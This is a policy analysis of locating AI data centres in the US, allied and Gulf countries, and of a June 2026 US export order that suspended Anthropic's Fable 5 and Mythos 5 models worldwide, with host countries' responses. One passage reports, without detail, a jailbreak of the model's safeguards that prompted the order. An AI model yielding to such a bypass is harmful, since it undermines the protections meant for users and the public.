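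In August 2026 Brookings proposed asking which assets and workloads can go in which countries, and under what conditions, instead of arguing about foreign data centres in general. Its paper defines the problem and leaves the answers to a series due over the following nine months. Google's charitable arm funds the project, and Google itself builds data centres around the world.

Enough is already known about the risks to give a first answer. The table compares the United States, a close ally such as Finland and a Gulf partner such as the UAE as locations for three kinds of work.

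| Work | United States | Close ally | Gulf partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a frontier model | First choice | Reasonable if American sites face long delays, with an agreement on security and legal access | Avoid for now |
| Research on unreleased models | First choice | Reasonable for a small, vetted team | Avoid |
| Everyday use | Suitable | Suitable, and sometimes required by local law | Suitable for older or open-weight models, with backups in another country |

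#### Training

Training has the weakest case for being done abroad, since no customer is waiting for an answer. It also concentrates most of the risks in one place, because it uses thousands of scarce chips, produces secret weights and is hard to move. The developer can save copies of the unfinished model so that an attack doesn't destroy months of work. But each copy is another set of weights to protect, and sending copies out of the country makes it harder to isolate the site.

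The case for building in an allied country depends on how long American projects take. At 24 months, the United States is faster than every country in the Carnegie model except the UAE, so a developer gains little by building abroad. If moratoriums and grid queues added a year, Finland and Canada would both offer better returns than the United States, with a modest loss of security. The UAE would also offer better returns, but with a greater risk of attack and a government whose interests differ more from Washington's.

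#### Research

Research needs fewer chips than a large training run, so the shortage of electricity in the United States is a poor reason to move it abroad. It can also be just as sensitive as training. Researchers run unreleased models thousands of times to test new ideas, and a spy could learn valuable methods from this work without copying any model weights. Brookings rightly groups research with training, even though running a finished model for research uses the hardware in much the same way as answering questions from the public.

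It may still make sense to build some of the most advanced AI computing in allied countries, because talented people live there and may not want to move. But they can often work over a secure connection to chips in the United States, which leaves fewer model weights abroad.

#### Everyday use

Of the work AI data centres do, answering customers' requests is the best suited to sites abroad, because it benefits most from being near customers and puts the least at risk. An operator can spread this work over many sites, so an attack or a dispute at one of them would cause a week or so of disruption rather than the loss of a year's work. The main danger comes from the model a site runs. A site in Abu Dhabi that served a company's newest private model, for example, would need defences like a research centre's.

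The share of computing that falls into this group may be rising. Brookings cites a McKinsey projection that, from 2027, running models will need more energy than training them, though a study by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute found the trend unclear. If McKinsey is right, American companies could put much of their future computing abroad without moving any frontier training.

#### Making the limits hold

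The same chips can train a model one month and run one for customers the next, so a limit on the type of work needs a way to enforce it. An American operator can keep records of large jobs and refuse those the agreement doesn't allow. The public terms of the Abu Dhabi agreement mainly cover who may use the compute, with much less on what those users may do with it.

Inspectors can check the size of a site more easily than what its chips are used for. Training frontier models takes many chips with very fast connections between them, while everyday use of the models runs well on smaller, separate clusters. If the UAE divides the other four gigawatts among several locations to survive air attacks, that capacity will be less suitable for training the largest models but nearly as good for serving customers. US inspectors would then have more sites to visit, but each site would be a less valuable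 target for theft or bombing.

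## What do host countries gain, and what do they fear?

A country can host a large American-run data centre and still have little control over the AI inside it. The site uses the country's land and electricity, but a US company chooses the customers, US developers own the leading models, and both have to obey the US government. In June 2026, one order from Washington led to the withdrawal of two leading models worldwide, including in countries that had agreed to host American sites.

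### What a foreign-operated site brings

Hosting a data centre improves a country's access to leading models less than its government might expect, because a company in Kenya, for example, can already use a model that runs in Texas. A local data centre mainly helps customers whose data must stay in the country.

Tax revenue depends on where the operator records its profits. Suppose a US cloud company's local subsidiary spends $300 million a year on running a site, and the parent company pays it those costs plus 8%. If the host taxes profits at 20%, it collects:

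$300 million × 0.08 × 0.20 = $4.8 million a year

A 100-megawatt site can earn more than $2 billion a year at full capacity, but under this arrangement most of the profit would go to the parent company. The host can also tax the land and the electricity, though governments often give up some tax to win a project. In September 2025 Brazil announced it would suspend federal taxes on data centre equipment. In return, companies would reserve 10% of their capacity for the Brazilian market and spend 2% of the value of their purchases on research in Brazil.

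Those conditions may be worth more than the tax. Ten per cent of a 100-megawatt site is about 5,000 leading chips, which together have more than ten times the computing power of the system Huawei offered Egypt. Local engineers learn more from building products on such chips than from replacing faulty servers. A site that sells all its capacity abroad brings construction work for a few years, then a modest number of jobs for technicians and guards.

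Hosting also doesn't guarantee influence over AI rules. Britain has had more influence than most countries because its AI Security Institute is good at testing models. The institute helped test the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 model before its release, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). But *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September the White House wanted US officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British institute saw them.

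### The order against Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its most capable models. The two were the same underlying model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Fable was on general sale with safeguards, while Mythos had some of those safeguards removed and went only to selected organisations, which used it to find and fix software flaws.

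The letter required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Amazon had raised concerns about a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards, and that the administration thought Anthropic had not taken those concerns seriously. Anthropic replied that the technique had found only a few minor flaws, all previously known, and that other public models could find them too.

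| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 June | Commerce requires licences for all foreign users, and Anthropic switches off both models |
| 26 June | Lutnick exempts a list of approved organisations, and their foreign staff, for Mythos only |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Ordinary customers therefore lost Fable for 19 days. Anthropic described the organisations approved on 26 June as American operators and defenders of critical infrastructure, so allied governments still had to wait. In his letter, Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

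#### The legal basis

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds for the order. The Export Control Reform Act lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence if an item might reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China or Russia. Mayer Brown calls it unprecedented to use these grounds for a licence requirement that covers every foreigner.

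It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. BIS had long treated remote computing as a service outside its rules. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that Anthropic has not released the technology to users, because they receive only answers, not the model's weights or source code. Commerce could reply that a rival might use the answers to train an imitation. But the regulations don't treat showing a foreigner a finished program as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

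An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued the US government on 23 June, a week before Commerce lifted the controls. Legal doubts give a host country little protection, because Anthropic had to comply the day it received the order and a lawsuit takes months. The government can also act quickly. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to.

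#### How allied governments reacted

Britain asked for an exemption from the US export controls on Anthropic and was told there was "zero chance" (Stan, *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*, 2026). The European Commission said the controls should not be discriminatory (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). The EU had a particular grievance because in early June it had negotiated access to Mythos for ENISA, its cybersecurity agency (German Marshall Fund, *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*), and lost it within days (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026).

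In response to the order, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said, "It is never a good idea to have one option." Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) quotes him and Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, who thinks Chinese open-weight models will be an attractive backup for some uses. France's prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced on 16 June that the country would adopt a model based on technology from the French developer Mistral (Kim 2026, in *Mythos Export Controls?*).

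Other leaders tried to get onto the approved list. The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models* reports on talks with Lutnick about a scheme that would give allied countries or companies access to the most advanced models. The EU was still negotiating for Mythos when Fable returned on 1 July, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). Meanwhile, the EU had access to an OpenAI cybersecurity model. This shows the value of Carney's advice, but the EU still depended on an American company.

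### What Washington could cut off

The June order applied to foreign users wherever the model ran. If Anthropic had been running Fable in Abu Dhabi, Emirati customers would have lost it too. A local data centre therefore doesn't protect a country's access to a closed American model.

Withholding chips would take longer to affect a host country. A government that already owns its chips could switch to an open-weight model, though it would have to test it first. Without new deliveries, its data centre would fall behind and need replacement hardware after three to six years. A ban on software updates would cause problems sooner, because attackers would eventually find flaws that the operator couldn't fix.

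A host country is at greater risk of losing access when an American company runs the site. The US government could order the operator to stop serving a customer, who would then lose the chips, cloud software and models together. The control that US officials value in American operators is therefore a risk to the host. A host government can reduce that risk by owning some chips and training local staff to run them.

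### US law and data stored abroad

Host governments also worry that American officials could read their citizens' data. The Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act of 2018, known as the CLOUD Act, requires a cloud or communications company under US jurisdiction to hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever it stores the data. Congress passed the law after Microsoft fought a US warrant for emails held in Ireland.

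Under the CLOUD Act, US officials need a legal order to get data, usually a judge's warrant if they want the contents of messages. Companies can challenge some orders that conflict with the law of a country that has a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States. Britain and Australia have such agreements, which also let British and Australian investigators request data directly from American companies.

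A foreign company with enough business in the United States can fall under the same law, so choosing a European supplier is not a complete defence. American suppliers can't promise immunity either. In June 2025 a Microsoft France executive told the French Senate under oath that he couldn't guarantee that US authorities would never obtain French data without French approval, though he said this had not happened so far.

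Intelligence gathering, which other laws govern, has probably done more damage to trust. *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* (Kerry, 2026) compares the June order to Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks about US surveillance. Kerry, who was acting commerce secretary when the story broke, recalls that President Obama reassured Americans that the surveillance didn't apply to US citizens, which alarmed people in other countries. The EU's highest court has since struck down two agreements on sending data to the United States.

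### Do "sovereign" clouds solve the problem?

American cloud companies have responded with "sovereign" services, which promise more local control. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud, based in the German state of Brandenburg, is separate from the company's other regions and uses staff who live in the EU, but Amazon still owns it. Delos Cloud, which runs Microsoft's software for German public bodies, goes further because it is a subsidiary of the German software company SAP.

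The table compares these services with a site that a local company owns and runs using American chips and open-weight models.

| Fear | Amazon's sovereign cloud | Delos Cloud | Local site with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A US order for data | Possible, though keys held by the customer help | Less likely, but SAP has a large US business | Unlikely if the owner has no US business |
| Loss of closed US models | No protection | No protection | No effect, because the site doesn't use them |
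| Loss of software updates | No protection | The site keeps running but becomes less secure | Chip software becomes less secure |
| Loss of new chips | No protection | No protection | No protection |

Sovereign clouds therefore help more with privacy than with a cutoff. In September 2025 SAP and OpenAI announced plans to offer OpenAI's models to the German public sector through Delos. German staff would run the servers, but an order like the one in June would still require OpenAI to withdraw the models.

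Customers can protect stored data by holding the encryption keys themselves. But AI work usually requires decrypting the data, so a government with very sensitive records would also need confidential computing, or its own servers.

### Four ways to respond

| Choice | Example | Main gain | What the country still depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the US package | Qatar | Up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028 | US approval, and American operators for up to two-thirds of the chips |
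| Demand local control | Germany | Local staff and stronger protection for public data | American software, models and chips |
| Mix US and Chinese suppliers | Malaysia | A fallback and a stronger bargaining position | US licences for most large projects, and Huawei's small output |
| Build its own | France | Models that Washington can't withdraw | Nvidia chips |

A country can combine these choices. Qatar's agreement leaves up to 100,000 chips for its national AI company, while France uses American clouds alongside Mistral. A sensible government would choose separately for each kind of work. It could keep police files on a local system and let its tourist board use whichever chatbot is best.

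#### Europe

Official EU figures, which Nolan (2026) cites in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, put the share of the EU's technology that comes from abroad at more than 80%, and the share of its cloud computing at 70%. The European Commission announced its response on 3 June, nine days before the order against Anthropic. It wants to triple the EU's data centre capacity over five to seven years and estimates that its wider plans for chips, cloud and AI need €422 billion ($490 billion) over a decade.

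That may only stop Europe from falling further behind. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the power use of AI data centres worldwide will more than triple between 2025 and 2030. The planned investment averages $49 billion a year, less than 8% of what US hyperscalers were expected to invest in AI in 2026, and the Commission has not settled who will pay.

European cloud companies may not get much help from government contracts either. Nolan reports that only about 10% of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong sovereignty standard, with the rest open to all suppliers. Cristina Caffarra, an economist who campaigns for European technology, called the package "very feeble". A stricter rule would give local companies more customers, but hospitals and ministries might have to pay more for less capable services until those companies caught up.

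*What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), from the Berlin think tank GPPi, offers two readings of US policy. In the first, the administration has no clear plan for the Exports Program. Officials disagree about whether to promote or restrict exports and expect companies to supply the strategy. In the second, the programme is a tool of trade policy that could tie other countries more closely to American suppliers. Washington might, for example, offer restricted chips or models only to governments that also buy American cloud services.

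GPPi expects both readings to be partly true. The June order fits the first, because Commerce cut off foreign customers while asking companies to put together AI packages for them. The November export rule's exemption for American-owned companies fits the second, although BIS presented it as a security measure. GPPi gives no example of Washington making a government buy the whole package to get one part.

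European governments have reason to keep alternatives to US technology, because a well-organised US administration could use its control deliberately and a disorganised one could cut off an ally without thinking through the effects. GPPi wants governments to decide which parts of the AI supply chain they should invest in, which they can share with similar countries and where they can accept dependence.

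Some European companies could grow by working with the Americans. GPPi notes that Nokia, Ericsson, Schneider Electric, SAP and Siemens showed interest in the Exports Program. They mostly sell products that an American package needs, such as network equipment or industrial software. Mistral is in a harder position because it competes with American model developers, but the programme's home-market exception could let it supply the model for a package in France.

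The most visible changes so far are in security services. The German Marshall Fund reports that the domestic intelligence agencies of France and Germany chose replacements for Palantir, an American data analysis company. The Fund expects Europe to move its national security data to European systems while businesses keep using American ones. That split seems more realistic than full independence from American technology.

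#### Malaysia

Malaysia gained a large industry by doing business with both the United States and China. Many of its data centres use American chips, and Chinese customers account for about half of their capacity. The November rule limits renting to Chinese companies, which threatens that business.

Huawei couldn't fill the gap. Half of Malaysia's capacity is about 700 megawatts. If only a fifth of that went to AI chips, it would power roughly 70,000 leading Nvidia chips. That is more than Huawei's 2026 output under the low estimate Feith gave the Senate, and nearly half of Huawei's output under his high estimate.

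Malaysia's trade minister told operators to comply with the rule, which suggests the government values American chips above Chinese customers. Bloomberg had reported the government's interest in Huawei for its own system two months earlier, so the rule can't explain that interest. Using Huawei would replace one dependence on the United States with one on China. Malaysia would need local staff, its own encryption keys and independent checks to gain much control over the system.

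#### Brazil

GPPi names Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya as likely targets of the Exports Program because Chinese technology companies already do a lot of business there. Brazil has good reason to worry about depending on Washington, because in July 2025 President Trump imposed extra tariffs on its exports and cited the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro. Brazil's government may expect Washington to use chip exports in similar disputes.

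The November rule also makes it harder for Brazilian companies to grow, because they have to wait for licences that American-owned competitors generally don't need. The safest way for a Brazilian developer to get chips quickly may be to become the junior partner of an American company.

Brazil has some bargaining power because it has land, renewable electricity and a large market, and because Huawei is considering offering its chips in Latin America. Brazil could insist that American operators reserve compute for local universities and start-ups, as its 2025 tax offer did, and that they train Brazilian engineers to run the site. It could also ask the United States to approve trusted Brazilian companies in advance, which would remove much of the disadvantage without weakening the customer checks.

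### Do stricter conditions push hosts away?

Kerry argues that the June order badly damaged the administration's own plan to export American AI. He counts about 135 government-funded sovereign AI projects in 46 countries, which suggests that many governments want alternatives. But buyers have not abandoned American chips since June, and Egypt and Qatar chose them in the autumn. Leicht told Axios that no other country, including China, was close enough to the United States in chips or data centres to make Washington reconsider.

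Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton business school, told Nolan that unilateral control might increase American leverage in the short term but encourage allies to reduce their dependence on the US later. A government can't replace its chips in a few months, but it can fund a local cloud company now and favour it when contracts expire.

The public complaints in June were mostly about dependence, sudden withdrawal and the exclusion of foreigners, and rarely about security requirements. Guards, chip counts and customer checks also protect the host's hospitals and banks. G42 accepted costly conditions because it knew what it would get in return. Small buyers, which Huawei can supply, are more likely to leave over strict conditions, because a long security audit could cost a large part of a project's budget.

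Hosts would have less to fear if the United States limited its power to withdraw service. An agreement could require 90 days' notice before a model is withdrawn and let the operator keep an older version running in the meantime. It could also guarantee security updates for chips already installed. The German Marshall Fund proposes a transatlantic working group to settle such disputes before they reach customers. Washington would almost certainly want an exception for emergencies, and in June one reported jailbreak was enough for it to act the same day.
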